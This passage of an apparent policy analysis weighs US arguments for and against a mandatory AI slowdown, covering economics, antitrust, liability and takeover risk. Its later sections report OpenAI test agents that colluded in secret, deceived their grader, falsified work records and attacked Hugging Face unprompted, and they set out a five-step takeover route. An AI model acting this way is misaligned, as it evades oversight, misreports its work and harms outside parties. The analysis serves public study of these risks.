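At home, the government promotes American AI by using it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1, and the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The AI Action Plan also calls for agencies to buy only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". These purchases give companies references and access to large organisations, but provide little of their revenue. Benjamin Todd,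 in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July.

### The government's own indicators

According to the Council of Economic Advisers' figures, the United States has a large lead in AI investment and a smaller one in performance. In 2024, private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States and $9 billion in China. The Chinese government spent an estimated $56 billion on AI in 2025. Adding that to China's private investment reduces the American lead from twelve to one to less than two to one, though the two Chinese figures cover different years and the comparison leaves out American public spending.

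The Council describes the performance gap between countries' best models as "relatively small". It cites a Microsoft finding that the best model from Israel, the last of seven countries with a model in the top 200, was only 11 months behind the American frontier. That supports the claim that the lead is short, but it also suggests that a short lead has not prevented American companies from dominating the market.

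The comparison is weakest on adoption. About 10 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2025, while 45 percent of businesses in another data set paid for an AI subscription. About 40 percent of workers used generative AI at work. China's government has set very high targets for adoption, but the Council's international figures cannot show whether China is ahead or behind. They rely heavily on traffic to ChatGPT and Claude, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer in China.

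### What AI adds to the economy

The economic case against a slowdown begins with the investment boom. The Council calculated that AI-related investment raised US GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council under President Barack Obama, reached a much lower figure in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He estimated in November that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom.

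Imports probably explain much of the difference. When an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP. American output doesn't change until someone uses the servers to produce something. Furman found that most of the money goes to imports, and considered the evidence of productivity gains so far "debatable and not large".

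The larger prize is future productivity, about which economists disagree enormously. The Council collected estimates of how much AI will raise GDP, most of them over about ten years. A rough calculation shows what a delay would cost on three of them. Suppose that the gains arrive evenly over ten years, that a slowdown postpones all of them by four months, and that the American economy is worth $32 trillion a year:

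| Estimate | GDP gain after ten years | Annual cost of a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9 to 1.6% | $10 billion to $17 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | About $75 billion |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20 to 45% | $210 billion to $480 billion |

Even the middle figure is a serious loss. But the calculation overstates it, because a slowdown at the frontier would not delay the gains from models that already exist. Businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, and the Council notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. A firm that has not yet learned to use this year's models would lose little if next year's models arrived four months late.

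The Council also analyzes only "narrow" AI. It leaves out systems that could do everything humans can, which are the ones that worry supporters of a slowdown, on the grounds that they would lead to explosive growth and a very different world. The highest estimates of AI's benefits are for AI nearly that capable. An official who uses those estimates to show the benefits lost to a delay should also count the dangers of AI that powerful.

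### Which slowdowns would affect customers

Most of the 2026 proposals would leave existing products on sale. How much they would affect commerce depends on what they restrict:

| Type of slowdown | Models already on sale | The next model |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before use in AI research | No effect | Customers can buy it during the wait |
| Testing before release | No effect | Late by the length of the tests |
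| Capability thresholds | Could force a withdrawal | Blocked until it meets the safety requirements |
| Halt to training | No effect | Does not arrive until the halt ends |

Amodei's waiting period would affect customers least, and it would interrupt sales less than the administration's temporary ban on two of Anthropic's models did in June. Customers would be affected later, when the generation of models after next arrived a few months late.

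Delaying a release for testing would cost companies money because new models lose value quickly. According to the Council, the price of a given level of AI performance falls at least ninefold a year. At that rate, a model that waits 60 days loses about 30 percent of the price it could have charged at first. If every American company had to wait, competition would push prices down more slowly, and each would lose less. But Chinese companies would not have to wait, so their open-weight models would be closer to the best American product on the market. This is the strongest commercial argument against mandatory testing, and it applies most to customers who need the best available model.

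Investors might react to a mandatory slowdown before companies lost any sales. On November 5, 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried partly that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. They also worried about financing and returns, so the fall does not show how much a slowdown law would cost.

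Based on Furman's figures, a slowdown that ended the data centre boom and all the spending that comes from higher share prices would lower GDP by about 0.6 percent, or roughly $190 billion a year. This is a rough limit on the immediate damage. It would hurt, and a financial crisis could make it worse. A 60-day waiting period would be very unlikely to do so much harm, because companies would still need chips to serve existing customers and train later models.

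A company can plan its spending around a fixed wait of 60 days, but Amodei's proposal would also let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. Lenders would have to allow for a possible extension just as a new data centre opened. Congress could reduce that uncertainty by setting a maximum wait or requiring the agency to publish the test results that would trigger an extension, though a strict maximum would limit the time available to fix a dangerous model.

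## The domestic case against a mandate

Several objections to a mandatory slowdown would stand even if China had no AI industry. A company that fears its own technology can stop building it without a mandate. A mandate might also protect the leading companies from competition or let them collude. The risk of lawsuits already gives developers a reason to be careful, and no agency knows how fast AI ought to develop.

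### A worried company can stop by itself

Michael Kratsios made the simplest of these arguments on Fox News on September 20. A company that believes its technology is unsafe can just stop, he said, and does not need anyone to force it, according to a Business Insider story summarised by the Chinese news site ifeng. Sacks had written much the same a week earlier, and Bessent repeated it in October. They are right about the law. Antitrust law applies to agreements, so a company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

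The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone falls behind and makes the world little safer, because its rivals carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position this way. The table below illustrates the problem with invented numbers. The first number in each pair is what company A gets, the second is what company B gets, and higher is better.

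| | B slows | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A keeps going** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

A law can change this by taking, say, 2 points from any company that keeps going. When B slows, A now gets 3 by slowing and 2 by keeping going. When B keeps going, A gets 0 by slowing and −1 by keeping going. Slowing is better in both cases, as it would be with any penalty above 1 point. An executive can therefore sincerely want a legal limit and still refuse to slow down first.

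The table assumes that the companies choose only once, but in reality they choose again every few months, and each can threaten to speed up if the other cheats. Cheating then gains a company 1 point now and costs it 2 points in every later round. A company will keep its word if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. That condition is easy to meet, but the threat works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and it fails if one burst of progress could decide the race.

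The table also assumes that a company that slows alone gains nothing. But if much of the danger comes from the company's own next model, slowing may be worthwhile whatever its rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh found something close to this for high levels of danger.

Some of the people most worried about AI agree with Kratsios that the companies should stop, a position they call SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes SURA because he wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) objects that this is much the same as the openly nationalist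 case for racing, because in both a group that trusts itself speeds up. None of this supports letting the companies decide the matter alone, since SURA's supporters also want people who leave the companies to warn governments.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a way to go first that sacrifices less. A company would stop work on new capabilities, move its staff to safety and products, and resume training if no rival followed. With the table's numbers, ten rounds of racing give each company 10 points. A company that slows for one round gets nothing in that round, then 27 points over the other nine if its rival joins in, or 9 if the rival does not. Slowing is therefore the better choice if the rival has more than about a 6 percent chance of joining. But when progress compounds, a company may lose much more than a point by slowing for one round. Irving also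 warns that the plan would require companies to judge ambiguous evidence, which they seldom act on.

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that a company can slow down on its own. It postponed pretraining its next model, though no incident had prompted the delay, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic has also put off full internal use of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. More than 100 employees moved to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

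Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. Investors did not obviously punish the company, though a newly listed share moves for many reasons, and this one had fallen below its offer price the week before. Amodei argues more generally that caution attracts staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practice persuaded them, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

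So the zero in the table is probably too low, but Anthropic's own waiting period is still far shorter than the one it wants the law to require of everyone. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate Anthropic from losing control of its AI. On that assumption, 14-day waits gain at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540. Research continues during a wait, so all these figures are too high, but the gap between them roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to do the same.

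The officials' advice is also hard to reconcile with their argument about China unless they expect few companies to follow it. If every worried company did, American AI would slow down about as much as under a mandate, and Chinese labs would gain about as much time.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks accuses Anthropic of frightening the government into strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-weight models as competitors. He calls the regulator it wants a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for long queues. Kahn (2026) recounts the quarrel in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

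Fixed compliance costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If testing and outside evaluators cost a company $50 million a year, Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, would spend less than 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance. A rival with revenue of $500 million would spend 10 percent.

Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. These limits protect most start-ups, but a company just reaching the frontier would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious rival to Anthropic.

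How well the charge fits depends on the measure:

| Measure | Who would bear most of the cost | Would it favour Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The smallest frontier companies | Somewhat, since it already has them |
| Waiting period | Whoever has the best model | No, when Anthropic is ahead |
| Capability thresholds | Companies with the weakest safety work | Yes, if the law copied its methods |
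| Tighter chip controls | Nvidia and Chinese labs | Yes, since it competes with Chinese models |

The waiting period is the hardest measure to explain as regulatory capture. It would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If that means greater than the best existing model's, a company catching up could deploy its new models immediately while the leader had to wait. A leading company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to propose such a rule.

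Sacks also argues that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Open-weight models are the main alternative to a few closed ones, and a strict law could hurt them badly because their developers cannot recall a model after publishing it. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models, but adds that these models only partly prevent concentration because training and running them still takes a lot of compute.

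Kahn answers Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although they must follow rules on food safety and labour. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But restaurants are cheap to open, while only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, so losing even one to regulation would matter much more.

Dave Karpf, who has long studied technology executives' manifestos, shares Sacks's suspicion but wants more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere but notes that they did not stop Anthropic from going public. He thinks the September plan would require the whole industry to do what Anthropic already does, and that Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they became inconvenient.

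Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Supervisors inside banks have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily have neither advantage. If they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. Amodei's plan partly answers this objection, because his September essay asks governments to make the evaluators compulsory.

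The risk of regulatory capture is therefore a poor reason to have no law, though it is a reason to keep Anthropic from writing it. Companies can shape the voluntary accord that Trump's administration prefers even more easily, since they agreed to its terms and can legally ignore it.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Companies could escape the trap in the payoff table by agreeing to slow together, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and sell something.

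A court that did weigh the reasons might still reject safety as one of them. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this argument an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would have to consider that losing defendants pay three times the damages and that state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials choose not to.

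The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the risk is low. If each signs a contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's output still depends on another's test. A formal agreement is the riskiest, and the terms that would make it reliable, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also be the best evidence against the companies in court.

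Some advocates of regulation oppose an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. AI prices fall ninefold a year, so if a joint slowdown delayed that fall by four months, customers would pay about twice as much at any given time as they otherwise would. This is an upper estimate, because cheaper chips and better software would continue to reduce prices, but companies under pressure to show a profit could welcome an excuse to compete less.

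Agency guidance, a narrower measure, may be enough for much of the cooperation that companies want. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) describes joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources, none of which requires delaying a product. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. But guidance would not reliably protect a pause, because it does not bind private plaintiffs such as the four consumers who sued in September.

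A mandate would need no antitrust waiver. If a statute orders every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, a company that stops is obeying the law, and Felstead writes that this is plainly not a conspiracy. The antitrust objection therefore applies to voluntary agreements and counts in favour of a mandate. Anyone who distrusts private deals between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should prefer a public rule that Congress has debated. If the government offers neither a mandate nor a waiver, each company can only slow down on its own.

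### Liability

Sacks has said developers are responsible for making their technology safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Without a regulator, much of the pressure to do so must come from the threat of lawsuits.

Someone who suffers harm can sue a developer for negligence. The claimant generally has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused a foreseeable harm. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution when

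*B < P × L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the reduction in the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a two-week delay costs a company $1 billion and removes a 1 percent chance of $300 billion in damage. The delay is worth $3 billion, so a careful company would accept it. In principle, liability makes companies slow down whenever slowing is worth the cost, and Congress never has to choose a speed. It also applies to every American developer, so it works like the penalty in the payoff table.

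California is now testing this. On November 16, 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). METR had found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI could argue that nobody had seen agents cooperate like this before, but no developer will be able to make that argument after the next attack. In this way, liability gradually raises the standard of care even before a court rules.

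But litigation is slow. California sued four months after the attack, and a judgment may take years, while developers release new models every few months. OpenAI had paused parts of its training long before the suit. Axios reports that Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", so shock may have influenced the decision to pause more than fear of a court did.

The case also tests liability only for a fairly small harm. For a catastrophe, the formula fails because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. If a delay would make a $10 trillion disaster 1 percentage point less likely, it is worth $100 billion to society but less than $10 billion to Anthropic, which could lose no more than its whole value. If the delay costs $20 billion, Anthropic has no financial reason to accept it. Insurance could fill part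 of the gap for smaller disasters, but after an AI takeover there might be no court in which to sue.

Liability could do more than it does now. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for harm. Tougher enforcement would strengthen the objection to a mandate, but only for damage that a company can afford to repair. OpenAI faces one lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another for allegedly taking too little care. Both plaintiffs could win, because the law allows OpenAI to be as careful as it likes as long as it does not agree with its competitors on how careful to be.

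### Setting a speed limit

A government that wanted a slowdown would still have to decide what to slow. Amodei admits that someone must find a principled line between routine uses of AI in research and a model that builds its own successor. If the law instead imposed a waiting period on models with "significantly greater capabilities", lawmakers would not need to define self-improvement, but they would need to define "significantly".

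Anthropic's own rules show how hard it is to apply a threshold for AI progress. According to SmarterX, which produces a podcast on AI, one of the company's thresholds for automated research is a doubling in the rate of progress. METR's November estimate put Anthropic close to that threshold. Nobody can yet measure the speed of research well enough to reliably distinguish a 2.1-fold increase from a 1.9-fold one. Managers can use their judgement when applying an internal policy, but under a law, billions of dollars could depend on the difference.

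The technology also changes faster than the rules. According to an article in Lawfare, the definitions in many state and federal bills may not cover future models. Amodei himself worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind. If an agency needs a year to revise a threshold and a new generation of models arrives every six months, the threshold will usually be one or two generations out of date.

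Sacks predicts long queues of models waiting for approval. Their length would depend mostly on staff. If five companies each produce two frontier models a year and a test takes 60 days, one team can test six models a year and four are left waiting. Two teams could test twelve, and the queue would disappear. Qualified testers are scarce, though. Karpf often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, far above what federal agencies normally pay.

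Companies would have several ways around a limit:

- **Small steps.** If a wait applies only to models at least 20 percent better than the last, a company could release five that are each 10 percent better. Together they amount to a 61 percent improvement. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.
- **Relabelling.** Anthropic's own waiting period exempts safety and security staff. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work. Evaluators inside the company would have to judge which it was.
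- **Paying the fine.** A company with annual revenue of $65 billion earns $10 million in about 80 minutes. A fixed fine of that size would change nothing, so penalties would have to rise with revenue, or the agency would need the power to stop a training run.

These problems would make any limit imprecise, and some companies would probably evade it for a while. But the problems are much easier to solve inside one country than between two governments that distrust each other, because American inspectors can enter American companies, read their records and question their staff under oath.

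The government also does not have to find the perfect speed. Nobody chose the present one, which results from competition and may be faster than any of the companies would like. Officials already made such rough decisions, without a published threshold, when they held up new models in 2026 and forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them. Congress could make a limit expire after two years unless it voted to renew it, so an overly cautious limit would only delay progress by some months. Congress could not similarly undo the damage if companies built a dangerous system too soon.

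## What officials say about AI takeover, and the evidence

An overcautious mandatory slowdown would delay progress by some months. Whether that delay is justified depends largely on the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Trump calls the idea a hoax, while his officials have been less definite. Between them, they make several independent claims: a takeover will not happen, the people who warn of it have bad motives, warnings are no help without solutions, and a capable president or an American victory will keep the country safe.

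### "Things that won't happen"

Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's first major speech on AI at a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He added that safety concerns still mattered, but that governments should concentrate on the benefits.

Trump went much further in September 2026. In Ireland on September 13, he complained that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Deccan Chronicle 2026, *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'*). The next day he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax (ABC News 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*), and told the conference in Los Angeles by phone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu 2026, *I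 am the Hoax Buster*).

Trump seems to dismiss the warnings about AI mainly because people have predicted disaster before. On September 21 he compared them to earlier predictions that "We'll all be dead", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). He has also grouped them with warnings about climate change. It is fair to discount a warning from someone who has raised false alarms before, but the September warnings came from people who build AI systems and see test results that outsiders do not. Also, a takeover could happen only once, so its absence so far is weak evidence that it won't happen.

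His remarks about robots don't address the scenario Amodei described, in which a swarm of software agents takes over the internet. Such a swarm would need only access to computers.

### Motives, solutions and safeguards

Several of Trump's allies question the motives of people who warn about AI. On September 14, Vance said that frontier companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. Huang, who is not an official and might sell fewer chips under a slowdown, said the fears were designed to generate cybersecurity business, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*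 (2026).

Trump himself asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. In any case, motives affect only how far to trust a person's word. Executives' motives would matter a great deal if the case for takeover risk rested only on their predictions, but since July it has also rested on records of what AI agents did.

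Bessent instead told Axios on October 2 that alarmism without solutions was not leadership, Stan reports. It's reasonable to ask an executive for solutions, though a warning can be correct before anyone has a remedy. Amodei had also published a three-step plan by then, so Bessent's disagreement was with the solutions proposed. Bessent compared the companies' requests for regulation to Hannibal Lecter, the fictional murderer, asking someone to stop him, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

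His stronger point is about responsibility. In September he told the companies that the government "cannot absolve you of responsibility" and refused to shield them from liability (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). If a federal agency had approved a model that later caused a disaster, its developer would probably cite the approval in court. Congress could prevent this by specifying that approval is no defence, and Amodei's November outline would leave liability intact.

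Trump claims that the country already has its safeguard, a strong and smart president. As evidence, he said his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so a president can act against a dangerous product, but only if he knows about it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, within days of starting to work together, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Trump's term also ends in January 2029, after which the safeguard would depend on his successor.

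Winning the AI race would protect the United States from a Chinese victory, but it would not by itself make American AI controllable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were American.

### What officials have conceded

The administration's record is less dismissive than Trump's posts. Hours after his remark about things that won't happen, Trump told reporters on the flight home from Ireland that he wouldn't downplay concerns about AI and that it would bring "more good than bad". Vance said on September 14 that the administration was "concerned" and wanted to regulate "smartly". Bessent attacked alarmism but said in the same interview that "we have to be prepared for every occasion". Trump has even supported a "kill switch" for AI, and the Future of Life Institute praised him for it in *Trump's support for an AI kill switch*.

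America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the most considered of these documents, says developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and limits its use where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. It also recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The plan doesn't mention takeover, but much of this research is also what someone worried about takeover would fund.

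These statements are consistent with the "hoax" claim if officials accept that people may misuse AI and deny only that AI may cause harm by itself. Trump's new "AI Force" fits this reading, since its task is "looking for BAD" actors, according to Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth*. But in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, which contradicts the idea that AI causes harm only when people misuse it.

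Reporters have had little success getting Trump to explain. When one asked on September 29 what a bad actor could do with the technology, he talked instead about what a good actor could do in medicine (Roll Call's *Press Gaggle*, 2026). Wilkins's *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (2026) reports that around the same time he abruptly ended a press session when a reporter began to challenge him about the hoax.

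### The argument for takeover risk

The argument is older than today's models, and in outline it runs like this:

1. Companies will build AI agents that plan and act better than people in most kinds of work, including AI research.
2. Training rewards whatever scores well, so an agent may learn to pursue something other than what its developers intended.
3. An agent can usually pursue its goal better if it has more resources and nobody can stop it. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
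4. Companies and governments will give such agents more and more important work, because those that refuse will fall behind.
5. Eventually the agents could keep control even if people resisted, and until then they would have a reason to hide any intention of doing so.

None of the steps requires an AI that is conscious or hates people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held. For a catastrophe by 2070, he multiplied

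*0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05*

Carlsmith reached his estimate of 5 percent by multiplying six probabilities. The first two are that powerful agents become feasible and that companies have strong reasons to build them. The third is that safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. The last three are that some agents seek power in harmful ways, that humanity permanently loses control as a result, and that this is a catastrophe. A reader who thinks the first two have since come true can set both to 1, which raises the result to about 10 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

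The sceptics Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, so a machine would lack it unless someone built it in. This is a good reply to films about vengeful robots but a weaker one to instrumental convergence, which requires only that an agent is trying to finish a task and people are in its way.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it. Hospitals, banks and armies adopt new technology slowly, and they can limit an agent's access, audit its work and keep people in charge of important decisions. This could stop a takeover at the fourth step even if the earlier ones held. But it depends on organisations keeping those limits when a competitor drops them. AI companies are also the quickest to adopt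 their own products, and they would be the first to give agents the most important work.

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of several steps, all of which must hold, so even an argument made of plausible steps can have an unlikely conclusion. But the steps are related. If agents routinely evade their developers, control is also more likely to fail later. Someone who lowers each probability separately, without accounting for this, will get an answer that is too small.

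### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the July incident from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' work. On July 8, OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that should have been working alone found a way to communicate and put most of their effort into deceiving the program that marked the test.

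The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and the agents that joined in were mainly trying to learn how the marking worked. They could already produce the right answers, but they believed the marking program would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built such a check, so the agents did not need the attack even to cheat.

This is strong evidence for the step about unintended goals. The agents often recognised that attacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, and most carried on. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, so "We should continue", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge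 ethical risks", but kept using the access it had. Another refused to take part, as a reader points out in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong.

Perhaps most surprisingly, the agents cooperated. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, and one coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to others. This cooperation gives companies that plan to use some AI agents to watch others reason to worry. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7 percent of the records investigators checked contained small falsifications. The agents meant to fool the marking program, but people would read the same records.

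The incident is much weaker evidence for the last step. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to stay in control of anything, and most of the activity stopped when their runs ended. OpenAI didn't have to fight them for control of its computers.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless thinks a further jump of this size could be enough to start a takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal view, she wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She describes a possible route:

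1. Agents secretly keep running inside an AI company without permission.
2. They weaken the systems that are supposed to detect them.
3. They recruit newer and more capable models.
4. The company hands more of its work to those models, until the agents control how it develops AI.
5. Governments and armies come to depend on the same systems, and the agents can seize physical power.

In late August, Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. Her "50 percent" is an impression rather than a probability, and the second half of the route may be much harder than the first. One commenter listed ways to seize power, such as weapons, robots and superhuman persuasion, and thought most would not be possible that soon. Another proposed that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task. That may well be right, but it doesn't make the behaviour safer, because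 communicating in secret and misleading an evaluator were both useful for completing the task.

Ordinary security also failed. Properly isolating the test computers from the internet would probably have prevented this attack. But customers pay for agents that can use the internet and other people's software, so isolation is not a solution once an agent is on sale. Researchers say better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

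The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they say the agents are often unreliable. They did not examine a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. A LessWrong reader objected to these terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American accident investigators get after a plane crash, required by law if necessary.

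### Skill at breaking into networks

A takeover would also require great technical skill. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The model was able to complete all 32 steps, which the testers estimated would take people 20 hours. In their report, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, the testers called this a step up over earlier frontier models, at a time when such skills were already improving rapidly.

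The result makes it easier to believe that an AI could spread through computer systems against their owners' wishes. It does not show whether an AI would try, because the model was told to attack the network. A real company might also have noticed the model and cut it off. The July incident is evidence of a willingness to attack without instructions, and the Mythos test is evidence of skill. A takeover would require agents with both, as well as an aim of staying in control, and neither case revealed that aim.

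Neither result settles Trump's claim. Together, though, they make "won't happen" much harder to defend as a statement of fact than "probably won't happen".

### What experts expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Among other respondents, who were asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so few of these researchers can have had a settled figure in mind. Only about 15 percent of the people contacted replied, and they may have been more interested in the question than those who didn't.

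About 68 percent of the respondents also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, so most of them would agree with Trump that AI will bring more good than bad. That view is compatible with a one in twenty chance of catastrophe.

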